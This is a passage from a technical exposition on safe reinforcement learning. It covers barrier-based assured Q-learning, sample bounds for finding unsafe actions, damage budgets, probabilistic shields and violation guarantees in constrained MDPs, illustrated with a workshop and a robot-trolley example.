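$$B^*(s,a)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if some policy }\pi\text{ then avoids all damage with probability one}\\-\infty&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the learner follows after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Any chance of damage, however small, rules a policy out. The handicap is then

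$$H_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathbb{1}\{B^*(S_\tau,A_\tau)=-\infty\}.$$

The learner can't compute $B^*$ from the definition, because it doesn't know the probabilities. But the table satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates each entry to the entries one step later:

$$B^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}B^*(S_{t+1},a')\;\Big|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right].$$

The logarithm is 0 after a harmless step and $-\infty$ after damage, and any chance of $-\infty$ makes the whole average $-\infty$. So a pair is safe if it can't cause damage immediately and can't lead to a doomed state, which is a state where every action is unsafe. A table filled with $-\infty$ also satisfies the equation, so the learner has to start from zeros, presuming every pair safe. (For deterministic systems, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*,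 show that all solutions except one spurious one describe regions where the learner can avoid failure for ever.)

The barrier separates safety from reward. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from a pair under policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted, and set it to $-\infty$ if the policy can cause damage. With $B^\pi$ defined like $B^*$ but for one fixed policy, the "separation principle" is

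$$Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+B^\pi(s,a).$$

The repeated term is intentional. If the policy is safe, $B^\pi$ is zero, and otherwise both sides are $-\infty$. The identity is therefore nearly trivial mathematically, but it is useful for learning because the barrier depends only on the damage signal. The learner can find out which actions to exclude without knowing any rewards, and the table stays valid if the rewards later change.

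Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate of each state-action pair's long-run reward and adjusts it after every step. Assured Q-learning also adds the barrier entry, so an action already identified as unsafe gets a value of $-\infty$ and is excluded from the choice. With suitable step sizes and enough samples of every pair, the estimates for safe pairs converge to the best achievable values, but only in the limit, whereas the barrier is complete after a finite time on average.

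### Five trips down a corridor

After each step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, with damage signal $d$, the learner updates only the entry $B(s,a)$. It sets this entry to $-\infty$ if $d=1$ or if every entry for $s'$ is already $-\infty$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The update involves no averaging, and an entry that reaches $-\infty$ stays there.

Suppose the workshop buys a robot trolley, which can brake or roll. If it brakes in the hall, it stays there. If it rolls, it moves onto a ramp too steep for its brakes. It then slides to the edge of a loading dock and, on the next step, falls, whichever action it takes at either point. Rolling out of the hall does no damage itself but leads to certain damage two steps later. Of the six state-action pairs, only braking in the hall is safe.

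All six entries start at 0. Suppose the trolley rolls out of the hall on every trip and elsewhere tries braking first:

| Trip | What happens | Entry that becomes $-\infty$ | Unsafe actions | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolls, brakes on the ramp, brakes at the edge | Edge, brake | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Rolls, brakes on the ramp, rolls at the edge | Edge, roll | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Rolls, brakes on the ramp, stops at the edge | Ramp, brake | 2 | 0 |
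| 4 | Rolls, rolls on the ramp, stops at the edge | Ramp, roll | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Rolls, stops on the ramp | Hall, roll | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 11 | 2 |

On the second trip, the learner doesn't yet rule out braking on the ramp. The larger of the two entries for the edge is still 0, because the learner hasn't tried rolling there. On the third trip both are $-\infty$, so the learner rules out the step that led to the edge. The $-\infty$ values spread back one state at a time, and only from states where the learner has ruled out every action.

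From the third trip on, the learner ends the trip as soon as it reaches a state with no permitted action. *Assured RL* includes this early stop, which treats the damage as certain before it happens. Stopping takes no effort in a simulator, but in a real corridor someone would have to catch the trolley. Without that help, it would fall on all five trips and the handicap would be 15.

The update never marks a safe pair as unsafe, because a safe pair never causes damage or leads to a doomed state. So unlike the relaxed inspector, this learner doesn't have to tolerate wrong discards.

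### How many samples does it take?

The main theorem of Castellano and colleagues concerns a learner with a simulator. In each round it picks a pair at random from those it hasn't condemned, and the simulator returns a next state and a damage signal. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of samples until the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\frac{(L+1)\,|S||A|\,\log(|S||A|+1)}{\rho}.$$

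The lag $L$ is the number of layers of doomed states. In the first layer, every action can cause damage at once, as at the edge of the dock. In the second, every action can lead to the first layer, as on the ramp. The corridor therefore has $L=2$, which is also the delay between rolling out of the hall and the fall. (If no state is doomed, the formal definition gives $L=1$.)

The proof proceeds one layer at a time. Once the learner has marked everything in the lower layers as unsafe, each sample of an unsafe pair in the next layer has probability at least $\rho$ of revealing that the pair is unsafe. Finding that layer's unsafe pairs is then the same as the flawless inspector problem, with pairs in place of presses. The extra 1 in $L+1$ accounts for unsafe actions in states that aren't doomed, such as rolling out of the hall.

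The theorem defines $\rho$ as the smallest non-zero probability of any next state, which isn't enough. Suppose the workshop has one room and two actions, running press A and staying idle. The next state is certain, so $\rho=1$ and the bound is 4.4 samples. But press A jams in only 2% of its runs, so a learner that tries it every other round waits 100 rounds on average for the first jam. The proof works if $\rho$ also covers the probability of damage, which raises the bound to 220 samples in this example.

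With 20 states, 4 actions, $L=5$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is about 21,000 samples. The proof contains the same error about a sum of fractions as the proof for the flawless inspector, but the formula still holds because an earlier line of the proof gives a smaller bound (at most 15,300 in this example). For the corridor, the formula gives 35 samples, while the exact average is 15.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with the cost of finding a near-optimal policy. With a simulator, that takes on the order of

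$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\xi$ is the permitted shortfall in total reward. For $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total can't exceed 100. Getting within 1 of the best policy then takes on the order of 80 million samples in the same 20-state example. The barrier is cheaper because the learner only needs to know which outcomes are possible, whereas a good policy depends on how likely they are.

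The advantage depends on $\rho$, which does not appear in the second formula. If the probability of the rarest outcome were one in a million, the barrier bound would be about 2 billion samples. A learner that only needs a near-optimal total reward can ignore such an outcome if the penalty for damage is moderate, but one that must rule out damage entirely has to wait until it observes the outcome.

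A different method removes the lag from the bound. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, have the learner sample every pair equally often and then work out the consequences by computation. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it sees every possible outcome if each pair gets at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples. In the example, with $\delta=0.05$, this is 111 samples per pair or 8,880 in total. The barrier learner's bound at the same confidence is about 84,000. However, the barrier learner avoids a pair once it has condemned it, while the sampling plan tries every pair 111 times, including those that have already caused damage. The plan is better when samples are expensive and simulated damage is free.

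### How many of the samples are unsafe?

Castellano and colleagues use the bound on the total number of samples as the bound on the handicap, since the number of unsafe actions can't exceed the total number of actions. This bound is constant, but it counts every safe sample as unsafe.

Suppose only one of the 80 pairs is unsafe and it causes damage 10% of the time. The learner needs 10 samples of that pair on average, so its expected handicap is 10. It picks that pair once in 80 rounds, so the search takes 800 rounds. The theorem's bound, with $L=1$, is about 7,000.

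Counting only the unsafe samples gives a better bound. If $U$ pairs are unsafe and $m$ of them remain in the lowest unfinished layer, each unsafe sample exposes one of those with probability at least $\rho m/U$. Adding up the waits, as for the flawless inspector, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]\le\frac{(L+1)\,U\,(1+\log U)}{\rho}.$$

For the single bad pair, this is 20. Safe states and actions no longer affect the bound, so a large environment with few dangers can still have a small handicap.

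The number of damage events has a much simpler limit. After each one, the learner never repeats the state-action pair that caused it. There can't be more damage events than unsafe pairs, so there are at most 80 in the 20-state example, with certainty and for any $\rho$. An owner who cares more about broken trolleys than about risky decisions would find this limit more useful than the theorem.

### Learning without a simulator

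The theorem doesn't cover a learner that has to reach each state through its own actions. A robot, for example, can start a step at the edge of the dock only if its earlier steps took it there.

The handicap still has a constant bound if the learner can restart whenever it runs out of permitted actions. After an unsafe action, each step has a chance of at least $\rho$ of causing damage or moving the learner one layer closer to it, whatever the learner does. So with probability at least $\rho^{L+1}$, within $L+1$ steps, the learner suffers damage or reaches a state with no permitted action. Either way it condemns a new pair, and there are only $U$ of those. Hence

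$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]\le\frac{(L+1)\,U}{\rho^{\,L+1}}.$$

This gives 15 for the corridor, the same as the handicap when nobody catches the trolley, and 480 million for the 20-state example with all 80 pairs unsafe.

A long lag can make the handicap this large. For example, a start state where the learner can wait or go forward might be followed by five doomed states in a row. Each step has a 10% chance of leading to the next state and a 90% chance of sending the learner back to the start. Damage happens only after six unlucky steps in a row, so the learner goes forward from the start a million times on average before the first damage. With a simulator, it could sample the last state directly, and the theorem's bound for the whole search is about 1,850 samples. The handicap here is huge, but those million attempts cause only one damage event.

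The ability to restart also matters, because a robot that can't leave a doomed state adds one to its handicap with every step it takes there. Restarting too early is also a problem. If the trolley's trips always ended on the ramp, the learner would never see a fall and would keep rolling out of the hall, though nothing would break.

*Assured RL* tests a learner that follows its own path through a small maze, where hitting a wall counts as damage. Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 agents each with assured and ordinary Q-learning. Both groups found short routes at about the same speed, but the assured agents' wall hits levelled off while the ordinary agents' kept rising. The ordinary agents chose a random action one time in ten, including actions they had already valued at $-\infty$. A bad move in this maze always hits the wall immediately, so the experiment shows the benefit of not repeating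 a known mistake but doesn't test delayed harm.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proves bounds for a learner that has no simulator. The learner acts in episodes of fixed length and sees a noisy cost in each state. A state is unsafe if its average cost is above a limit. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the states it believes are unsafe to find other states where every action could lead to an unsafe one. It treats any transition it has never seen as impossible, so it explores freely at first and becomes more cautious as it sees more transitions.

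Like satisficing regret, their score is constraint violation without offsetting, here summed over the states visited. For $S$ states and $T$ steps, it grows as $\sqrt{ST}$ up to logarithms. No learner whose regret stays below a fixed fraction of the maximum can do better on every problem. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $g$, the total is at most of order

$$\frac{S}{g}+S^2A\,h^2$$

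for $A$ actions and episodes of $h$ steps, again up to logarithms. The second term contains no $\rho$ because a transition can take the learner by surprise only once.

This bound is independent of $T$ only up to logarithms, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as independent of $T$, because the learner's margin for error contains the logarithm of the number of episodes. Dividing the total by $g$ bounds the number of visits to unsafe states, but this leaves out the earlier actions that made those visits unavoidable, and the handicap includes those actions.

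### When every action carries some risk

In the workshop, a barrier learner would label all three presses unsafe, as the flawless inspector would, and if it could stay idle, it would do so forever. The same can happen with a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. If a series of slips could carry it from anywhere in the room to a wall, every state-action pair is unsafe and the barrier can't be used to choose between actions. The learner also takes a long time to discover this, because such accidents are rare.

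In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) reject a popular class of models because, they argue, any state in those models can eventually follow from any other, so no algorithm can avoid the unsafe ones. This difficulty arises only when every policy risks reaching a harmful state, because otherwise the learner can choose a policy that avoids it.

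In bandits, the relaxed inspector avoids this problem by replacing zero with a positive threshold. Castellano and colleagues offer no such test for sequences of decisions. Research on "shields", which block a learner's riskier actions, comes closer. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues note in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that shields with unconditional guarantees are often too conservative. Their shield permits an action if the safest choices afterwards would keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps below a limit. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

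Brorholt and colleagues assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible but must estimate their probabilities as it explores. Suppose an action's estimated risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the learner may never find out that it was acceptable. An optimistic shield allows it, which gives the learner data but may cause harm. They compare the two shields by experiment.

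The zero-risk problem would be trivial for a learner that starts with a complete map of possible transitions and unsafe states. The barrier $B^*$ depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the learner could compute it before its first step, and its handicap would be zero. The probabilities of those outcomes matter only when the risk limit is positive.

### A budget of damage events

Another way to relax the rule is to allow a fixed number of damage events per trajectory. Let this budget be $J$. The constraint becomes

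$$P_\pi\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}D_{t+1}\le J\right)=1.$$

Suppose the workshop runs an eight-hour shift with a budget of one jam, and each hour the learner picks a press or stays idle. If the learner's policy depends only on the hour, it can run a press in only one of the eight hours, because two runs could cause two jams. It can earn at most 10 on average, by running press C once.

A learner that remembers whether a jam has happened can do much better, because it can keep running presses until the first jam and then stay idle. The best plan is to run press B until the last hour and, if there has been no jam, finish with press C. This plan averages about 55. Press C jams in 30% of its runs, but the learner has no reason to save the budget in the last hour.

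To allow such plans, Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget $j$ to the state. It starts at $J$ and falls by one after each damage event. A new damage signal equals 1 only when $j$ drops below zero, so the problem again has the zero-damage form and the barrier method applies. They prove in the budget paper that policies based on the state and the remaining budget can match any policy that uses the full history.

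This multiplies the number of states by $J+1$. With a budget of 5, the 80 pairs become 480. A shortcut is to compute the smallest budget that makes each original pair safe:

$$j^*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,p(s'|s,a)>0}\left[\mathbb{1}_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}j^*(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_d$ is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum accounts for the worst possible outcome, and the minimum accounts for the best response to it. The learner starts with every value at zero and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. It may then take an action whenever $j^*(s,a)\le j$. The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the 8,880 samples in the earlier example are enough for every budget at once.

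In the workshop all three presses have $j^*=1$, whether they jam in 2% or 30% of runs. A budget therefore limits the damage but doesn't make the learner avoid the more dangerous presses. It also wouldn't help an owner who wants to run press A indefinitely, because the jams would eventually exceed any budget. Castellano and colleagues assume in the budget paper that every trajectory ends.

The handicap stays constant, but it now counts only actions that risk exceeding the budget. Total damage can keep growing because each shift has a new budget, so a thousand shifts may produce a thousand jams with no unsafe actions.

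The budget paper compares this rule with a limit on average damage, the more common kind of constraint. In a two-action example, one action earns 1 and causes 1 damage each time, and the other ends the episode. With a budget of 5, the learner takes exactly 5 damage in every episode. With an average limit of 5 and no memory, it picks the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. It then exceeds 5 in a third of episodes and 10 in about 13%. (The budget policy also meets the average limit, so the variation comes partly from the lack of memory.)

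*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general form of the budget, in which costs can be fractions and later costs count for less. Discounting makes the guarantee much weaker. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 1, a learner that does no damage in its first 22 steps could do damage in every later step and stay within the limit.

A budget can also be a probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts with a permitted probability of breaking a safety rule and divides it among the possible next states as the episode goes on. The shield uses earlier samples to estimate a range for each unknown transition probability, then assumes the worst case within those ranges. With high confidence, this keeps the chance of a violation in any episode within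 the limit. It doesn't limit the number of failures over a learner's lifetime, because a 1% chance per episode means 10 expected violations in 1,000 episodes.

### The robot-navigation experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed in a five-by-five square with an obstacle in the middle. The robot can only choose a new heading, and it turns gradually, so it must start turning well before it reaches a wall. Hitting a wall or the obstacle counts as damage. They divided each coordinate into 21 values and the heading into 8, which gives 3,528 states. With 8 actions, the barrier has 28,224 entries.

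In the first stage the robot learned only the barrier. It ran two million episodes from random starting positions, choosing at random among actions it still presumed safe. Each episode ended after a crash or 100 steps.

In the second stage, the task was to reach a goal on the other side of the square. One agent used the finished barrier, while the other used ordinary Q-learning from scratch. Both received a penalty for distance from the goal, minus 100 for a crash and plus 100 for arriving. At several points in training, the experimenters ran 100 test trips with exploration switched off. The agent with the barrier arrived safely on all 100. The ordinary agent arrived safely on 49 after 20,000 episodes and on 49 again after 50,000. The agent with the barrier also usually took fewer steps, although it kept further from the obstacle.

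The comparison leaves out the two million episodes the assured agent used to learn the barrier. That is 40 times the 50,000 episodes the ordinary agent had at the later test, so the experiment doesn't show which method learns faster from scratch. It supports the narrower claim that a robot with a finished barrier learns a new task more easily. This matters most when one robot has many tasks in the same room, because the barrier doesn't depend on the goal.

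The paper doesn't report how many crashes occurred in the first stage. If the robot took only actions it presumed safe, there were at most 28,224, one for each entry in the table. Thousands of crashes would hardly matter in a simulator, but few owners would accept that many with a real robot.

The grid probably explains some of the caution. Each cell covers a range of positions and headings, and a crash from any of them marks that action as unsafe for the whole cell. A finer grid would leave less safe space unused, but halving the spacing in both position coordinates, the heading and the action would make the table 16 times larger, with about 450,000 entries. This is one reason to replace the table with a neural network.

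## Do constrained reinforcement learning algorithms bound the number of unsafe episodes?

The barrier rules out every action that could lead to unavoidable damage, so it can't help when all actions carry some risk. Most theoretical work on safe reinforcement learning limits average damage instead. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), and several algorithms for it have guarantees of "zero" or "bounded" violation. Whether such a guarantee limits the number of failures depends on how the violation is added up.

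### A limit on average cost

The learner acts in episodes of $h$ steps, and each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. Before each episode the learner picks a policy $\pi$. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under that policy and $C(\pi)$ the expected total cost, the goal is

$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le b.$$

In the workshop, an episode could be an eight-hour shift, with a cost of 1 for each jam. The owner's limit of 10% per run becomes $b=0.8$ expected jams per shift. A whole shift on one press gives 0.16 expected jams on press A, 0.4 on press B and 2.4 on press C.

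The best permitted policy now runs press C for an average of 1.6 hours of the shift and press B for the rest. This earns 67.2, compared with 64 for running only press B, which leaves half the allowance unused. To average 1.6 hours, the learner has to choose partly at random. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random.

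Counted by the hour, as in the bandit, this ideal policy adds 1.6 unsafe actions to the handicap in every shift, forever. A constrained MDP therefore can't promise a constant handicap in the original sense. The closest equivalent is the number of unsafe episodes, meaning those whose policy has an expected cost above the limit:

$$E_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{C(\pi_t)>b\}.$$

A shift with three jams isn't unsafe by this definition if the policy averages 0.8 or less.

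### The usual square-root result

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for a learner that starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. All four are optimistic about both rewards and costs, like the doubly optimistic learner for bandits. An optimistic learner may choose a policy that breaks the limit, but it then collects data on that policy. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the estimated cost of that pair is typically wrong by about $1/\sqrt n$. Over $T$ visits, the errors $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt T$ add up to about $2\sqrt T$, so regret and total violation both grow as the square root of the number of episodes.

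Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, list this rate for five earlier algorithms. For four of them, the bound on both scores is of order $h^2\sqrt{S^3AT}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. For a workshop with one room and three presses, that allows about 111,000 excess jams over a million shifts. (This figure and similar ones below leave out constant factors and logarithms unless stated otherwise.)

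### Zero violation with a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues asked whether a learner could keep the square-root regret with much less violation. Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$, whose cost $c_0$ is below the limit, and it knows both the policy and the cost. The difference $m=b-c_0$ is the safety margin. In each episode, the learner does the following:

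1. Estimate every reward optimistically and every cost pessimistically.
2. If the pessimistic estimate of $\pi_0$'s own cost is at or above the midpoint between $c_0$ and $b$, play $\pi_0$.
3. Otherwise, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $b$, and play the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The learner finds this policy by linear programming, hence the "LP". With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it plays satisfies the limit, so the number of unsafe episodes is zero. The leading term of the regret is

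$$\frac{h^3}{m}\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

which is $h/m$ times the usual bound. In the workshop, if $\pi_0$ runs press A all shift, the margin is 0.64 and this factor is 12.5.

The margin allows the learner to explore. Suppose the learner knows press A well and knows nothing about press C, so it has to assume that press C jams on every run. It can still replace one hour on press A with one hour on press C in up to 65% of shifts, because the expected cost is then at most 0.8 even in the worst case. A smaller margin allows fewer such trials and slows learning, and a margin of zero allows no trials.

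OptPess-LP never has to give up on a good press, unlike a bandit learner with a constant handicap. It can test a suspect press forever without an unsafe episode, because the limit already allows for the jams those tests cause.

The guarantee leaves out a fraction $\delta$ of runs, in which every episode might be unsafe. Restarting the algorithm can turn it into a constant bound in expectation. Let the learner work in stretches of 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, and set $\delta$ to $1/4$, $1/16$, $1/64$ and so on. The expected number of unsafe episodes over an endless run is then at most

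$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^i\,4^{-i}=1.$$

The learner may play only $\pi_0$ for many episodes at the start. The bound on the number of these episodes is of order $h^4S^3A/m^2$ when the margin is below 1, which is 30,000 shifts in the workshop.

### Bounded violation with an unknown safe policy

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is given the cost of a safe policy, and therefore the margin $m$, but not the policy itself.

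The learner plays the policy with the highest estimated reward minus a penalty weight times estimated damage. After each episode, it raises the weight if the estimated damage was above a tightened limit $b-\epsilon_t$, and lowers it otherwise. The damage estimates are optimistic, meaning they err low, so all the caution comes from the tightening $\epsilon_t$, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$.

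Liu and colleagues measure violation as

$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-b\big)\right)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. With high probability this total stays below a constant for every $T$, and the regret has the same leading term as for OptPess-LP. Let $X_T=h^2\sqrt{S^3A\,T\log(T/\delta')}$, where $\delta'$ is a small fraction of $\delta$. Apart from lower-order terms, the proof bounds the sum inside the brackets by

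$$8X_T+8h^2\sqrt T-10X_T+\text{constant}.$$

The first term covers errors in the estimated costs, the second comes from the Lagrange multiplier, and the third is the total tightening. The first two grow without bound, but the tightening grows faster and cancels them. The combined total is bounded because the learner aims below the cost limit often enough to make up for the times it goes over.

The constant is also very large. With all constant factors and $\delta=0.05$, the tightening stays above half the margin for the first 88 million shifts in the workshop, or about 240,000 years at one shift a day. The bound allows for the largest possible excess, 7.2 jams, in each of those shifts. The bound is surely very loose, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes.

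### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The brackets in this bound enclose the whole sum, so episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. If 500 episodes exceed the limit by 0.2 and 500 fall below it by 0.2, the recorded violation is zero, even though 500 episodes were unsafe and their excesses add up to 100. If the two kinds alternate, the recorded violation never rises above 0.2, but the number of unsafe episodes keeps growing by one every two episodes. A bound on this kind of violation is therefore not a constant-handicap guarantee, even if we count unsafe episodes instead of unsafe actions.

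Algorithms that adjust a price can produce this pattern. Press C earns 2 more per hour than press B and causes 0.25 more jams per hour, so it is the better choice when the price of a jam is below 8. A learner that always plays the best policy at the current price runs press C all shift when the price is just under 8 and press B all shift when it is just over. If it runs press C every fifth shift, it averages 0.8 jams and earnings of 67.2 per shift, the same as the best permitted policy. Its regret and recorded violation are both zero, although the expected cost of every fifth shift is three times the limit.

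Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed these swings in simulation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard Lagrangian algorithms of Efroni and colleagues broke the limit throughout the simulations. Changing the learning rate altered the frequency of the swings but not their size.

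Cancellation can also hide in the policy that a learner returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. (This $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall in reward, unlike the slack in the bandit test.) They treat two cases:

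| Requirement on the returned policy | Episodes needed | In the workshop, for $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most $b+\varepsilon$ | $SAh^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 6,100 |
| Expected cost at most $b$ | $SAh^5/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ | 960,000 |

Here $m$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves, and one hour's profit of 10 counts as a reward of 1. The first rate is the best possible even without a safety limit, so a limit that the learner may break slightly makes learning no harder, up to logarithmic factors. The second rate matches the best possible for a learner with a simulator that can start from any state.

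The algorithm also sets a penalty per unit of damage. It re-estimates the transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and it rounds the penalty to a grid of values. Both steps limit how closely the chosen policies can depend on chance errors in the data, which removes the extra factors in earlier bounds. The learner knows the reward and cost functions from the start, though Liu, Li and Yang say the results extend easily to unknown ones.

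The stricter requirement takes longer because the learner must aim for a lower limit, $b-\Delta$ with $\Delta=m\varepsilon/(2h)$. Errors in its model add about $\sqrt{SAh^3T}$ to the total cost over $T$ episodes, while the lower limit subtracts $T\Delta$. The subtraction exceeds the added cost once $T$ passes $SAh^3/\Delta^2$, which gives the rate in the table up to a factor of four.

The returned policy $\bar\pi$ picks one of the $T$ policies used in learning at random and follows it for the whole episode. Its excess cost is therefore the average over all learning episodes:

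$$C(\bar\pi)-b=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-b\big).$$

Liu, Li and Yang call the result a zero-violation policy, but it may include policies that break the limit, as long as safer ones offset them. The theorem also does not bound the number of unsafe episodes during learning.

### Violation without cancellation

The stricter score moves the brackets inside the sum:

$$V_T^+=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-b\big)_+.$$

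Efroni and colleagues defined both scores and showed that two of their four algorithms, which use linear programming, keep the stricter one to order $\sqrt T$. The other two use Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable penalties for violating the constraints. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the score with cancellation for these two, and they left open whether such algorithms could also bound the stricter one. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers matter in practice because they need much less computation and work with neural networks.

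Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient algorithm that updates both its policy and its penalties for violating the constraints step by step. Their regularised version gives the learner a small bonus for randomness and pulls the penalty towards zero. Near a penalty of 8 in the workshop, the learner then divides its time between presses B and C instead of switching completely. The swings die down, and the policy settles close to the best permitted one. They proved a rate of $T^{0.93}$ for both regret and violation. The regularised algorithm beat the standard one in the simulations, but with settings chosen by experiment, because the settings from the theorem take many episodes to show a benefit. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) later reached the $\sqrt T$ rate with an efficient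 algorithm of this type.

Neither rate is constant, and a bound on $V_T^+$ limits the number of unsafe episodes only indirectly. Müller and colleagues point out that at most $V_T^+/x$ episodes can exceed the limit by $x$ or more. If $V_T^+$ is $\sqrt T$ after a million episodes, at most 10,000 of them can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. If it is $T^{0.93}$, the bound is 3.8 million, which is more than the total number of episodes.

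Like satisficing regret, this bound doesn't cover smaller excesses, so every episode could still be slightly unsafe. A learner can correct for this by aiming below the real limit. Suppose its total violation over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt T$ and it lowers its target by $T^{-1/4}$. Every episode that breaks the real limit then exceeds the target by at least $T^{-1/4}$, so at most about $T^{3/4}$ episodes can break the limit, or 32,000 in a million. The lower target can also reduce total reward by up to about $T^{3/4}$.

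SUCBVI, the step-wise algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, has a constant bound up to logarithms, but the bound relies on a gap between the limit and the cost of the least costly unsafe state. Policies in a constrained MDP have no such gap, because the learner can mix a safe policy with an unsafe one to exceed the limit by an arbitrarily small amount. When Xiong and colleagues ran algorithms for constrained MDPs in their own setting, the algorithms converged to the best policy under an average limit, which may still enter unsafe states occasionally.

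### Unsafe at first, safe afterwards

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives a constant bound without cancellation. The rewards may change arbitrarily from episode to episode, but the average costs stay fixed. If a strictly safe policy exists, the paper's algorithm, CV-OPS, finds one within a constant number of episodes. It then uses that policy much as OptPess-LP uses its known safe policy $\pi_0$, and with high probability satisfies the limit from then on. The number of unsafe episodes is therefore at most the number spent finding the safe policy.

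Without prior knowledge of what is safe, a learner cannot be safe from the start and also have regret that grows more slowly than $T$. This holds even in bandits, according to a 2022 result by Bernasconi and co-authors that Stradi and colleagues cite. Stradi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ must have a regret bound that depends on the margin.

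*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to learners with several goals, such as high profit and low electricity use in the workshop. A policy's shortfall on a goal is the distance between its value and the best value that any safe policy achieves for that goal. The operator gives each goal a weight, and the learner looks for a safe policy that keeps the largest weighted shortfalls small.

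The main algorithm, CSTRL, also has to learn those best values, so in every round it runs one policy for the overall task and one for each goal. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, then with high probability all these policies satisfy the limits. A second version explores once without any weights and can then compute a safe policy for any weights the operator chooses, with no further trials.

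CSTRL stays safe by randomising. If a promising policy might cost as much as $u>b$, the learner plays the known safe policy instead with probability

$$\frac{u-b}{u-c_0}.$$

Suppose the data are consistent with press C causing between 0.8 and 4 jams per full shift. The learner then runs press C in one shift out of six and press A in the others. Even if press C caused 4 jams per shift, the overall average would be exactly 0.8.

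This randomisation brings back a form of cancellation inside a single episode. When the draw picks press C, the learner uses it for the whole shift and expects 2.4 jams. That shift still counts as safe under the theorem, which averages over the draw. A learner that chose press C every sixth shift on a fixed schedule would use it just as often, but each of those shifts would count as unsafe. An owner who cares only about the average number of jams has no reason to prefer either learner. But "zero violation" offers little protection to an owner whose machine would be wrecked by two jams in one shift.

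Li and colleagues then remove the need for this prior knowledge in two steps. A learner that knows a safe policy but not its cost can run that policy until it has measured the margin well enough. In the workshop, with a million shifts planned and $\delta=0.05$, this takes at most about 22,700 shifts, constants included, and none of them is unsafe.

If the learner doesn't know a safe policy either, it starts with an estimation phase that may be unsafe. This phase works like a game between two learning algorithms, where one chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs and the other shifts weight to the cost that is highest relative to its limit. The phase ends when the observed costs are too far below all the limits for chance to be a plausible explanation. The learner then treats a random choice among the policies it has tried as its known safe policy. Choosing this way is safe on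 average, although some of the individual policies may be unsafe.

Let $t_s$ be the length of this phase. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every later policy satisfies the limits, and the total violation without cancellation is at most $h\,t_s$. For $n$ limits on total cost per episode, $t_s$ is at most of order

$$\frac{h^4S^2A+n\,h^2}{m^2},$$

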